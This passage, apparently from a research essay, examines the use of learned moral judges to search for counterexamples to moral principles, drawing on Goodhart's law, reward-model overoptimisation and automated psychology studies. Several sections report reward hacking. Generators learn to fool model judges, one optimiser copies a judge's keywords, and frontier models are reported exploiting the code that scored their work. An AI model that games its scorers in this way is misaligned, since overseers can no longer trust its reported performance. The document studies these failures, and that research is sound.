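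That function was too crude for large numbers. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases where the relationship changes beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design limit. A principle can restrict a search to cases beyond such a point. In most stories, someone who cuts or hits another person is committing assault. The principle "an act is permissible if everyone affected agrees to it" restricts the search to acts like tattooing and boxing, where injury is a much weaker sign of wrongdoing. A stand-in that had learned to associate injury with wrongdoing would often be wrong about such acts.

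*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional form the easiest to beat, because Bayesian adjustment corrects for it. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, because the measure can work well across all ordinary cases and then fail abruptly beyond them.

A causal form arises when someone changes a feature that usually accompanies the goal but doesn't produce it. Graphic stories tend to be about serious wrongs, so a generator might raise the stand-in's score by adding graphic detail that gives people no more reason to object.

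Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different aims. Here, that agent could be a generator rewarded for stories in which the stand-in's verdict conflicts with a principle, such as that it is always permissible to return lost property. The generator could write about a man who returns a wallet with all the cash still in it, then add that everyone who heard about this was disgusted with him. People would find the added sentence odd and still approve of the man, but a stand-in might condemn him. Additions like this sometimes flipped models' verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, so the generator would have a weakness to exploit.

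Manheim and Garrabrant compare such incentives to the story in which a colonial bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras. The generator doesn't need to understand that it is deceiving anyone, since training can reinforce whatever sentences raise the score. Gao and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for active manipulation of the measure, and considered the models in their experiments too weak for that.

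### When a few errors are enormous

If the model's errors are normally distributed, very large ones are extremely rare, so a case with an extreme score will usually have a fairly extreme human verdict too. Heavy-tailed errors make it more likely that an extreme score comes from a single huge error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with t > 0 as x grows.

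Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out what this does to selection. Each item has a true value V and an independent error X, and the selection keeps items whose total is at least t. If the error's tail is thin enough and V has no upper limit, the average true value of the kept items grows without limit as t rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and V's tail is sufficiently thinner, then under mild further conditions

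$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid X + V \geq t] = E[V]$$

In a counterexample search, catastrophic Goodhart would mean that the cases with the most extreme scores are no better on average than cases picked at random.

Stand-ins that make these two kinds of error can have the same correlation with people. Suppose people's objections to 10,000 permitted acts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. One stand-in makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of half a point. Another predicts people perfectly on 99% of the acts, but scores half of the rest five points too high and the other half five points too low. Both correlate with people at .89. The ten acts that a stand-in with no errors scored as most objectionable would be about 3.4 points more objectionable than average. The first stand-in's top ten would be 3.0 points above average, and the second's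 only 1.4, because the roughly fifty acts it scores too high fill the top of its list.

Strictly speaking, ratings on a fixed scale can't be heavy-tailed. The scale limits how large an error can be, but it can also leave a real counterexample tied with harmless acts at the worst possible rating.

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models for chatbots gave to tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, but the evidence about the errors is indirect, and neither model was a moral judge. GPT-4o-mini rated the honest marathon runner about five points too low, so errors of that size occur, at least on items that researchers designed to cause them.

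El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give a rough limit on how selective a search can safely be when errors have thick tails. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of ρ, keeping a smaller share of cases than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The limit is about 14% at a correlation of .99 and about a third at .95. A search that keeps ten cases out of 10,000 keeps 0.1%, far below both limits. With normally distributed errors, they find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law, so the warning depends on how common huge errors are.

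### When errors depend on the case

These calculations mostly assume that the model's error on a case is independent of what people think of the case and what the principle implies about it. Kwa and colleagues say this assumption seems to fail in practice for reward models. It also fails for moral stand-ins, and the consequences depend on the kind of error.

Some models exaggerate, rating bad acts as worse than people do. The error is then positively correlated with people's objection. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the normal model to this situation. If c is the covariance between H and e, both measured as distances from their averages, the expected human score of cases above a high threshold is approximately the threshold multiplied by

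$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(H) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(H) + \mathrm{Var}(e) + 2c}$$

With variances of 1 for H and 0.25 for e, the factor falls from .80 when c is zero to .71 when c is 0.25, so exaggeration makes the scores more misleading. But the correlation between M and H rises from .89 to .94, which means the stand-in ranks the cases better. A philosopher who only wants to choose which cases to show people first has little reason to worry about exaggeration.

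Picking cases by the model's score does more harm when the model's errors are larger on contested cases. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, human scores have a standard deviation of 1. The measure is exact for cases more than one standard deviation from the average, while in the middle band its errors are unbiased with a standard deviation of 2. The cases it scores at 3 or more then have an average human score of only about 0.3, and about 97% of them come from the middle band. Raising the threshold to 4 doesn't help. Language models have a similar weakness on contested cases, so a search may mostly return contested cases that look clear.

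Selecting by score does even worse if the largest errors fall on acts that people don't object to at all, such as harmless acts described in the language of cruelty. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a heavy-tailed example in which large errors occur with low true values. As the selection threshold rises, the average true value of the selected cases falls towards its minimum, which is worse than picking at random.

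Errors can also depend on the principle. For example, a chatbot's bias towards inaction can make it condemn too many of the acts that "maximise lives saved" requires. If this raises the share of acceptable acts that the stand-in condemns from 5% to 10%, the share of reported counterexamples that are real falls from 28% to 16% in the first example. For the principle "it is never wrong to do nothing", the same bias would make the stand-in agree with the principle too often, so the search would report fewer false counterexamples but miss more real ones.

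### Three strengths of search

The weakest search filters a fixed list of cases, written without reference to the stand-in's scores, and keeps those that score above a threshold. A longer list produces more finds but doesn't change the share that are real. Accuracy measured on a random sample applies to the whole list, so the formula for real finds works well if errors are independent. Checking only the finds also takes far fewer human judgments than checking the whole list.

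A best-of-n search has the generator write n cases and keeps the one with the highest score. Selection becomes stricter as n grows, which is why the harshest rating in the optimizer's curse example kept falling. The usual measure of this pressure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the selected outputs have moved from what the generator normally writes. For best of n it is

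$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 1.4 for n = 10 and 8.2 for n = 10,000. The generator itself doesn't change, and selection can make any particular case at most n times as likely as before. A garbled case that the generator writes once in a million attempts will therefore win a best-of-10,000 search at most once in a hundred searches.

The strongest search trains the generator on the scores. Each update builds on the previous one, so the generator can move far from its original cases. Gao and colleagues contrast this with best of n, which searches close to the original model. A garbled case that the generator once produced very rarely can become its usual output if it scores well. All the forms of Goodhart's law can then occur, and the scoring model's accuracy, as measured on the first round's cases, may not hold for later rounds.

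The judge's training data also limits how much searching is worthwhile. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models optimisation against a judge as choosing among independent normal draws with noisy feedback. For a judge trained on M comparisons and a search of KL divergence K, the true gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K passes about log M, searching harder adds little and risks overoptimisation. The paper's experiments fit this pattern for both best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, but they used a large reward model in place of people.

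If the errors were only independent and normally distributed, the true score would keep rising as the predicted score rose, though more slowly. Gao and colleagues point out that the true score eventually fell in their experiments, so other kinds of error must have been involved. They mainly suspect the extremal form.

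## What happens when systems are optimised against learned judges?

Theory predicts that picking cases by a model's score will favour the model's errors, but not how soon this will noticeably harm the results. Measuring that requires two scores for every output, one from the learned judge and one from whoever the judge is supposed to predict. Paying people to rate outputs at every stage would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters.

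### A large model in the role of the raters

The experiment has five steps.

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters takes the place of human raters. OpenAI had built it for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues call it the gold model.
2. A language model writes pairs of replies to the same instruction, and the reply with the higher gold score counts as the preferred one. The team produced 100,000 comparisons this way and kept a tenth of them for testing.
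3. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learn to predict these preferences. They are the proxies.
4. The team optimises replies against one proxy. It uses either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning.
5. The gold model scores the resulting replies. Its scores play no part in the optimisation.

As optimisation continued, the proxy model's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose, levelled off and then fell. In a counterexample search, the gold model corresponds to people's verdicts, H, and the proxy to the stand-in, M.

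### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the KL divergence between the optimised system and the original one. The general formula is

$$\mathrm{KL} = E_{x \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right]$$

Here π₀(x) is the probability that the original system produces output x, and π(x) is the probability that the optimised system does. The KL divergence is the average, over the optimised system's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. If a generator stops writing half of its usual cases and writes the rest twice as often, the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. The KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so the team used its square root, d = √KL.

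With the original system's average score set to zero, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. A large α means that optimisation brings quick gains at the start, and a large β means that the gains soon run out. The peak, where the slope is zero, is at d = α/(2β) for best of n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

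Invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 show what the best-of-n curve implies.

| Outputs searched, n | KL | Gold score of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

Most of the gain in gold score comes from the first hundred outputs, and the score peaks at about 1,400. After that it falls very slowly, because KL grows only with the logarithm of the number of outputs. A search would need about 200 billion outputs to undo the whole gain. On a curve like this, a philosopher who lets a best-of-n search run too long mostly wastes computing time. The bigger problem is that the proxy's score keeps rising, so the winning case appears to improve while its real quality slowly declines.

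The team chose the form of the best-of-n curve using searches of up to 1,000 replies, then successfully used it to predict the results of searches of up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable near the start, where its slope is infinite, which is presumably not true of the real data.

Nothing comparable slows reinforcement learning, whose KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. It also needed more KL than best of n to reach the same gold score, so KL values are not directly comparable between the two methods. At equal proxy scores, their gold scores looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak. Penalising movement away from the original system, a common safeguard, had about the same effect as stopping early, but the team warns that this result may depend on its training settings.

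### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Showing a proxy the same comparisons four times didn't improve the gold score, whereas four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

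Weak evidence suggested that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that error through model size or through the amount of training data. If that held for moral stand-ins, an ordinary accuracy test would be more informative than it looks. But the held-out comparisons came from the same source as the training data, and moral benchmarks differ a good deal from the cases a search produces.

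A larger policy (the system writing the replies) didn't exploit the proxy more than a smaller one, at least over the small range of sizes tested. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

Collecting new labels partway through should delay the fall. If the optimisation covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh proxy for each, and α and β stay the same, the curve for reinforcement learning gains a term:

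$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in later work, where repeated retraining on new human feedback slowed overoptimisation but each round brought smaller gains.

### The gold model is not a person

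Gao and colleagues measured how far a small model drifts from a larger "gold" model. Their experiment treats the gold model's judgements as correct, even where it is wrong about people or where people are wrong by their own standards. They point out that human error, such as a rater choosing a reply that only appears to be what they want, is a separate source of overoptimisation that their set-up can't capture. In the terms used for the counterexample search, they studied the gap between H and M with a substitute for H, and left out J.

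Using a gold model in place of people may also make the second layer look safer than it is. The gold model and the proxies all had the GPT-3 architecture, so they may share errors that people don't make. Optimisation can exploit a shared error without lowering the gold score. The team lists correlation between reward models as a reason its results might not transfer.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, searched up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxies, a curve based on √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. A log M curve explained 99.0%, so the data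 for those proxies don't clearly distinguish the two logarithmic forms.

Either way, robustness improves slowly with more data. If the achievable gain were proportional to √log M, a 500-fold increase in the number of comparisons M, from 600 to 300,000, would raise it by only about 40%. The same pattern appeared, with slightly more scatter, in a version of the experiment where a third of the labels disagreed with the gold scores.

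Their theory also gives a rough idea of when to stop searching. The upper and lower bounds they prove suggest that, if every comparison is relevant to the prompt, the useful number of outputs to search lies somewhere between √M and M, where M is the number of comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, that is between about 100 and 10,000 outputs, which is only a loose guide. The range can't be calculated for a general model simply prompted to judge moral cases, because there is no count of comparisons to use. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with real human preferences to future work.

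### When the judge is a prompted model

Many developers now skip the reward model and ask a general language model whether an answer is good. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested this on school mathematics, where the correct answers are known, so no gold model is needed. Small language models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters wrote solutions to word problems. A second model read each problem and solution, without the correct answer, and judged whether the final answer was right. Reinforcement learning then trained the first model to write solutions that the second would judge correct.

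The results for the 0.5-billion-parameter writer after 150 training steps depended heavily on the judge.

| Judge | Correct answers, before and after | Answers the judge accepts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

Accuracy on new problems rose by at most about four percentage points in any of the twelve pairings of writer and judge, and Wang treats gains of that size as within the noise. The 1.5-billion-parameter writer was able to improve, because its accuracy rose by 5.4 points when Wang rewarded it for answers that were actually correct, but the judges' rewards did not produce a clear improvement. The smaller writer showed no clear gain even from the correct rewards, so its flat result under the strongest judge can't be attributed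 to that judge. The weakest judges did cause the collapse in accuracy that occurred when they supplied the rewards.

Unlike Gao and colleagues, Wang saw no clear early period in which optimisation helped. The judges accepted some wrong answers from the start, and training steered the writer towards producing more of them. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 16% of the smaller writer's wrong answers before training and 47% late in training. It also accepted an answer from the larger writer about three children who drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, in which every step was right except the last, which gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

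In Wang's experiments, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were exploited less. The data don't settle whether the gap in ability between judge and writer also matters. The models were small and the runs short, but the result fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the writer's size made little difference. For someone building a counterexample search, both findings suggest improving the judge before worrying about how capable the generator is.

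Exploitation doesn't require training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimiser that found a judge was sensitive to certain keywords, although nothing in its history of earlier revisions suggested it. Copying the judge's phrasing was an easier way to score than doing the task precisely. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares exploitation across several kinds of optimisation and reports that the exploited system passed all 47 cases in a contract analysis test, while the clean version passed 68.1%. A generator that rewrites its stories after seeing their scores could find the same trick by using words that usually appear in the stand-in's condemnations.

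Model judges can even give high scores to answers with no content, although Wang saw no exploit that crude. Current models can also exploit a weak scorer, and METR, which evaluates AI models, has observed frontier models exploiting the code that scored their work. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold once models could deliberately manipulate a proxy, so relying on those curves for a generator built on a 2026 model would be unwise.

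### Jiminy Cricket

Moral classifiers have also steered other systems, under much weaker optimisation pressure. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, used one to restrain agents playing 25 text adventure games from the 1980s. Players type commands and earn points for progress, and 17.2% of the rewarded actions in expert walkthroughs were immoral. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code, marking the morally relevant events and rating each one's severity from 1 to 3.

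In each situation, a language model proposes commands and a learned function, Q, estimates how many points each will lead to. The team lowered the estimate for any command that the classifier condemned:

$$Q'(c, a) = Q(c, a) - \gamma \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[f(a) > \tau\right]$$

Here c is the situation, a is the command and f(a) is the classifier's score for how immoral the command is. The bracketed term equals 1 if that score is above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. With γ set to 10, the deduction effectively banned commands that scored above the threshold. The classifier was a RoBERTa-large model trained on the commonsense scenarios from ETHICS, and it scored 63.4% on the Hard Test. For comparison, the team ran the agent with the students' own annotations in place of the classifier, which they call an oracle.

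| Source of moral judgment | How the agent used it | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier | Ban above a threshold | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Classifier | Deduction in proportion to its score | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Classifier | Lost points for flagged acts | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Annotations | Ban | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Annotations | Lost points for flagged acts | 1.26 | 3.64% |

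Immorality is the total severity of an agent's harmful acts towards others in one episode, averaged over the games. The classifier's ban cut it by 39% and lowered it in 22 of the 25 games, with almost no loss of progress. The paper's text gives 64% and 23 games, but its tables don't support these figures. The annotations cut immorality by 96%, so a classifier that did only modestly better than chance on hard questions achieved about two fifths of that reduction.

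This agent could gain by exploiting the classifier, because misdeeds that the classifier missed could still earn points. Yet the agent with the classifier behaved better than the unrestrained one at every stage of training, with no late surge in harm. This is encouraging, but the test was mild. The agents completed less than 4% of the games, and they chose from commands that a separate language model proposed, so they couldn't invent new phrasings to get past the ban. The classifier also received only the command, phrased as a sentence beginning with "I", with no description of the situation, so it presumably missed some of the remaining harm from the start of training.

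The agent behaved less morally and played the games worse with a deduction proportional to the classifier's raw score than with a ban. The team attributes this to noise in the score. A counterexample search that ranks cases by small differences in rating has the same problem. It may do better to sort cases into a few broad bands and ignore the order within each.

The annotations themselves would make a poor judge for such a search. The students marked an act as immoral if it had a bad aspect, even if something else could outweigh it. They would mark a firefighter's break-in as immoral, but the counterexample depends on whether the rescue outweighs the break-in.

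### Delphi as a story editor

Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to choose sentences for stories. A version of GPT-2 trained on five-sentence stories received an opening sentence and wrote five possible continuations. Delphi scored the story so far with each continuation added, using the probability it gave to "good" minus the probability it gave to "bad". The system kept the highest-scoring continuation, or picked at random among the top candidates if several scored above 0.999. It repeated this until the story was complete.

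People rated the resulting stories for 100 openings. The stories chosen using Delphi scored 51.3 on care for others, compared with 39.3 for stories chosen in the same way using a classifier that detects positive sentiment. On how well things turned out for the characters, they scored 64.2, compared with 51.0. Language quality was about the same. Delphi's advantage over the sentiment classifier means it was doing more than picking cheerful sentences.

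This experiment used best-of-n selection followed by human ratings, which Gao and colleagues couldn't afford, but it applied very little optimisation pressure. Choosing the best of five uses 0.8 units of KL, and four rounds use at most 3.2, about as much as a single best-of-68 search. That is well before the peak of the invented curve above. The team tried only this strength and didn't report whether Delphi's scores rose faster than human ratings. The experiment therefore shows that a moral classifier can be a useful target at low pressure, but doesn't show how much pressure would make it stop being useful.

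Delphi's online demo received more than four million queries from the public, which according to Jiang and colleagues revealed both surprisingly good judgment and bias. They also list inconsistent verdicts, where a small change to the question changed the answer. Delphi rated practising drums as acceptable at 12:00pm and 12:15pm but as rude at 12:30pm. It rated killing a bear or a cute bear as unacceptable, but gave the wrong verdict for an ugly bear. It rated torturing a cat "in secret" as cruel and "behind other people" as bad, but "if others don't see it" as okay.

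Suppose a philosopher uses Delphi to test the principle "never torture an animal". The generator writes the three versions of the cat story, which describe roughly the same act, and the search keeps the one that Delphi labels acceptable. People would condemn all three, so the search has produced a false counterexample in only three attempts.

The team later selected 78,131 queries from the demo, mostly ones that mentioned race, gender or other identities, and had at least three people check or correct Delphi's answer to each. Adding these to the training data produced Delphi+. In a test of about 8,000 statements that a given group has a given human right, Delphi wrongly rejected 1.3% and Delphi+ wrongly rejected 0.7%. The two models were about equally accurate on the Norm Bank, so that benchmark alone would not have shown the improvement.

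### Rise and fall, or no rise at all?

The experiments differ on whether optimisation improves answers before it makes them worse, probably because good answers were easier to produce in some experiments than in others. Gao and colleagues' language model could already write some replies that the gold model scored higher than its average one, so choosing by proxy score found them. Wang's small writer models struggled to solve more problems but could easily produce fluent wrong solutions.

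A stricter search could find more real counterexamples or more false ones, depending on the principle. Against "maximise lives saved", a competent generator can write many variations on Transplant that people condemn, so the human score should rise for a while as the search gets stricter. Real counterexamples to a principle that philosophers have repaired many times are rare, and they are harder to write than cases that merely confuse the stand-in. If a philosopher trains the generator on the stand-in's scores, it will produce more of whichever kind is easier to write. In the earlier example with 10,000 cases, 28% of the finds were real. That share would fall to 11% if training tripled the stand-in's rate of false alarms from 5% to 15% and nothing else changed. Wang saw about the same proportional increase with the strongest judge.

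The specific numbers don't carry over to moral cases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns against fitting one universal law to experiments with different tasks, judges and measures, and applying such a law to moral cases would be an even larger extrapolation. A reply to an instruction can usually be made a bit more helpful, but a counterexample has to both satisfy the principle and offend people, and a small change to the case can stop it from doing both.

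A philosopher can still measure where the peak falls for a given principle, generator and stand-in. They could run searches that keep the best of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 cases, repeat each fifty times, and show all 200 winners to people. With fifty raters per case, the reading would again take about 83 hours in total. If the human conflict score stops rising between 10 and 100 cases while the stand-in's score keeps rising, the longer searches are finding the stand-in's mistakes.

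## What happened when cases found with a model of people were shown to people?

Several research teams have used a model of people to find revealing cases or better theories, then tested what they found on people. Most of this work is in psychology rather than moral philosophy. The results held up well when the model was applied to cases close to its training data, but badly when a search rewrote the cases until the model accepted them.

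### Looking for gaps in a moral theory

The closest precedent on a moral topic is *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), which used data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. The data were about 15 million answers to dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians, some of them animals. The researchers wanted a simple theory of how people choose and a way to find where it fails.

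Their theory gives each side a value:

$$v_{\text{side}} = \sum_i u_i l_i + \sum_m \lambda_m f_m$$

In this formula, l_i is the number of characters of type i on that side, such as girls, doctors or dogs, and u_i is the worth of one such character. The term f_m is 1 if principle m applies to the side and 0 otherwise, and λ_m is the principle's weight. The first version had two principles, one penalizing a side that the car can save only by swerving and the other penalizing a side that is crossing illegally. The two sides' values are converted into the probability of saving each side with the same formula that turns reward model scores into preferences.

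The team estimated all the weights from people's answers, so the theory describes what people choose, not what they ought to choose. A counterexample to it is a dilemma for which it predicts people's choices wrongly.

To find such dilemmas, Agrawal and colleagues trained a neural network on people's answers and listed the dilemmas where the theory's predictions were furthest from the network's, rather than from the answers themselves. They call this scientific regret minimisation, because it penalises the theory only for errors that a better predictor shows to be avoidable.

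### Why compare a theory with a model instead of with people?

Let H be the share of people in general who would choose an option, and y the share in the sample that happened to answer. P is the theory's prediction and M is the network's. If the noise in y has variance σ², then

$$E[(y-P)^2] = E[(H-P)^2] + \sigma^2$$

$$E[(M-P)^2] = E[(H-P)^2] + 2E[(H-P)(M-H)] + E[(M-H)^2]$$

The first term on the right is the theory's real error, which the researchers want to see. Suppose twenty people answer each dilemma and split about evenly, so the noise variance is 0.25/20, or 0.0125. If the theory is typically off by 0.1, its real squared error is 0.01, and more than half of its apparent error is noise. If the network is typically off by 0.05 and its errors are unrelated to the theory's, it adds only 0.0025. The network's advantage is greatest at the top of the list, because of the optimizer's curse.

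The drawback is that the network's errors replace the noise. Asking more people reduces the noise but doesn't correct the network's errors on dilemmas it predicts badly. Agrawal and colleagues prefer the network once the last two terms of the second equation add up to less than σ². That condition isn't quite enough, because a network that simply copied the theory would also meet it. The two terms would add up to a negative number, but every gap between the network and the theory would be zero, so the theory would look perfect. A stand-in that had absorbed the principle under test would hide counterexamples to that principle in the same way.

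Three of the dilemmas illustrate the method. The first two have the largest gaps between the theory and people's answers, and the third has the largest gap between the theory and the network.

| Who would die | People who answered | Chose to kill the humans | Theory | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four humans, or a dog and three cats | 649 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 16.8% |
| An old woman and a pregnant woman crossing illegally, or a dog and a cat | 924 | 5.1% | 59.1% | 25.8% |
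| A human crossing illegally, or an animal crossing legally | 2,541 | 30.1% | 69.9% | 27.2% |

Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the apparent counterexample in the first row came from wrong data and that the theory was roughly right. They had checked 44 similar dilemmas, and in each, between 11.3% and 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans. Ordinary sampling noise can't explain the first row, because 649 people would practically never produce 99.4% by chance if the true figure were around 17%. A fault in the recording or display seems more likely.

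They were surely right about the cats, but the same reasoning would also lead someone to dismiss a real exception. A philosopher's counterexample is often a case that people judge very differently from similar cases. People's ratings of shutting someone out of an elevator changed completely when the neighbour was replaced by a mosquito. A model that judged the mosquito case by its resemblance to the others would have missed the difference.

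### Did the repairs hold up?

The third row revealed a real gap in the theory. Its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference in worth between a human and an animal, so it often predicted that people would save the animal. The team added a principle that favours humans over animals whatever the traffic signal, and repeated the process for four rounds, adding preferences such as the young over the old and then interactions between preferences. The researchers chose each new principle by hand, partly to keep the network's accidental patterns out of the theory. The theory's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's.

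The team then picked three of the subtler patterns and ran preregistered experiments, for which it recruited 2,086 new people.

- **Criminals and dogs.** The theory had started to go wrong on dilemmas that set a criminal against an animal. In the experiment, people saved a criminal from the car less often than a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary adult man, by 11% to 28%. All 18 comparisons came out as predicted.
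- **Children crossing illegally.** People seemed to excuse a child who crossed illegally alone, but to excuse the child less if an adult was crossing too. Three of the four predicted differences appeared. The team also predicted no difference in eight comparisons where the child was crossing legally or there was no signal, and found none in seven.
- **The benefit of the doubt.** With no signal to show who was in the wrong, people treated a woman or an athlete in the car's path as halfway between a legal and an illegal crosser. They treated a man or a large person more like an illegal one. All eight predictions came out right.

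In total, 36 of the 38 predictions were correct. Eleven of those 36 were predictions of no difference, which are easier to satisfy because a small real difference can also fail to reach significance.

This is a far better record than the 28% of real finds in the earlier worked example, for several reasons. The network had learned from millions of answers to the same kind of dilemma, and no generator was writing new dilemmas to suit it. The researchers could also see each pattern in the original human answers before they ran the experiment. And they tested three patterns they had chosen as interesting, so the figure doesn't estimate how many of the objections to the theory found with the network were sound. Someone using a prompted model to search for counterexamples to "maximise lives saved" would have none of these safeguards.

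### Centaur as the reference

Scientific regret minimisation usually needs a huge dataset for each new experiment, because the network learns each one from scratch. Centaur, the language model that Binz and colleagues trained on human responses, might make such datasets unnecessary. They tried it on an experiment in which fewer than a hundred people chose between two products. Four experts had approved or rejected each product, and participants knew how reliable each expert was.

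A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, first proposed that people choose the product with more approvals and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This theory scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard measure of fit where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers looked at the ten responses that Centaur predicted much better than the theory did. In all ten, the participant had chosen a product that had fewer approvals but was backed by a more reliable expert. Replacing the strict tie-break rule with a weighted average of the two strategies lowered the theory's AIC to 71.7.

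*Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) automated the last human step. Another reasoning model received the theory's code and the responses that Centaur predicted better than the theory did, and rewrote the code. The process started from three textbook strategies. After five rounds, the theories averaged 80.7 and the best reached 71.7.

Both studies used Centaur to identify which of a theory's failures were worth explaining, but they still judged the repaired theory by how well it fit people's actual choices. Neither study showed new cases to new people, and both appear to have scored the final theory on the same responses that had guided the repairs.

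### A search run entirely on simulated participants

In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (September 2026), Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues took people out of the search altogether. Their system, AutoCog, runs a cycle of four steps.

1. A language model designs two experiments, each meant to tell two competing theories apart.
2. Centaur answers them in place of people, as 25 simulated participants who make about 96 choices each.
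3. The system compares both theories with Centaur's answers, and a language model decides which theory the answers favour.
4. A language model rewrites the losing theory or replaces it with a new one.

The task was again to choose between two products, now with numerical scores instead of approvals. The search began with two textbook theories: Take-The-Best, in which people look at the most reliable score on which the products differ and ignore the rest, and Tallying, in which they count how many scores favour each product. After 25 cycles and 50 simulated experiments, the team tested the surviving theories on ten experiments with human participants that were not used in the search. The typical error below is the root mean squared error, in percentage points.

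| Theory | Where it came from | Mean squared error on people's choices | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallying | Textbook | 0.161 | 40 |
| Take-The-Best | Textbook | 0.110 | 33 |
| Contextual relative advantage | Search on Centaur | 0.034 | 18 |
| Relative contextual salience | Search on Centaur | 0.021 | 14 |
| Two theories from a search on people | Same system, human participants | 0.018 each | 13 |

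*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes the earlier run of the system that produced the human-based theories. Those theories had an advantage because that run built them from these same ten experiments, but the best Centaur-based theory nearly matched them.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a search using simulated people can find something true of real people. Jagadish and colleagues explain the result by noting that Centaur only has to identify which theory better predicts people's choices. Suppose one theory predicts that 80% of people will choose product B and the other predicts 30%. If 65% actually choose it and Centaur predicts 75%, Centaur is off by ten points but still identifies the more accurate theory.

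The explanation only partly applies to counterexamples. A stand-in that is ten points off will still get a case like Transplant right. But scattered errors partly cancel across the thousands of simulated answers behind a theory of choice, while a counterexample rests on one case, which the search picked for its extreme score. People also never completed the fifty experiments that Centaur did, so the result doesn't show how often Centaur was right about individual pairs of products.

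Jagadish and colleagues also warn that such a search could produce "theories of Centaur rather than people". The search itself would not reveal this, because Centaur supplies all the evidence. They think they avoided the problem because their task was close to one in Centaur's training data. They recommend switching to human participants when the experiments move away from that data or when the competing theories start to make similar predictions. A counterexample search tends to meet both conditions, since philosophers' cases are unusual and a well-repaired principle matches people's verdicts in almost every case.

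Other researchers who want to automate psychology have similar worries. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) also proposes generating behaviour with models like Centaur, but its list of unsolved problems includes repeated calibration against people, the models' shortcuts and their bias towards Western populations. *auto-psych* (2026) includes human experiments in its loop. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds to the dispute over whether Centaur works as human minds do, but the dispute matters little here because the theories supply the mechanism.

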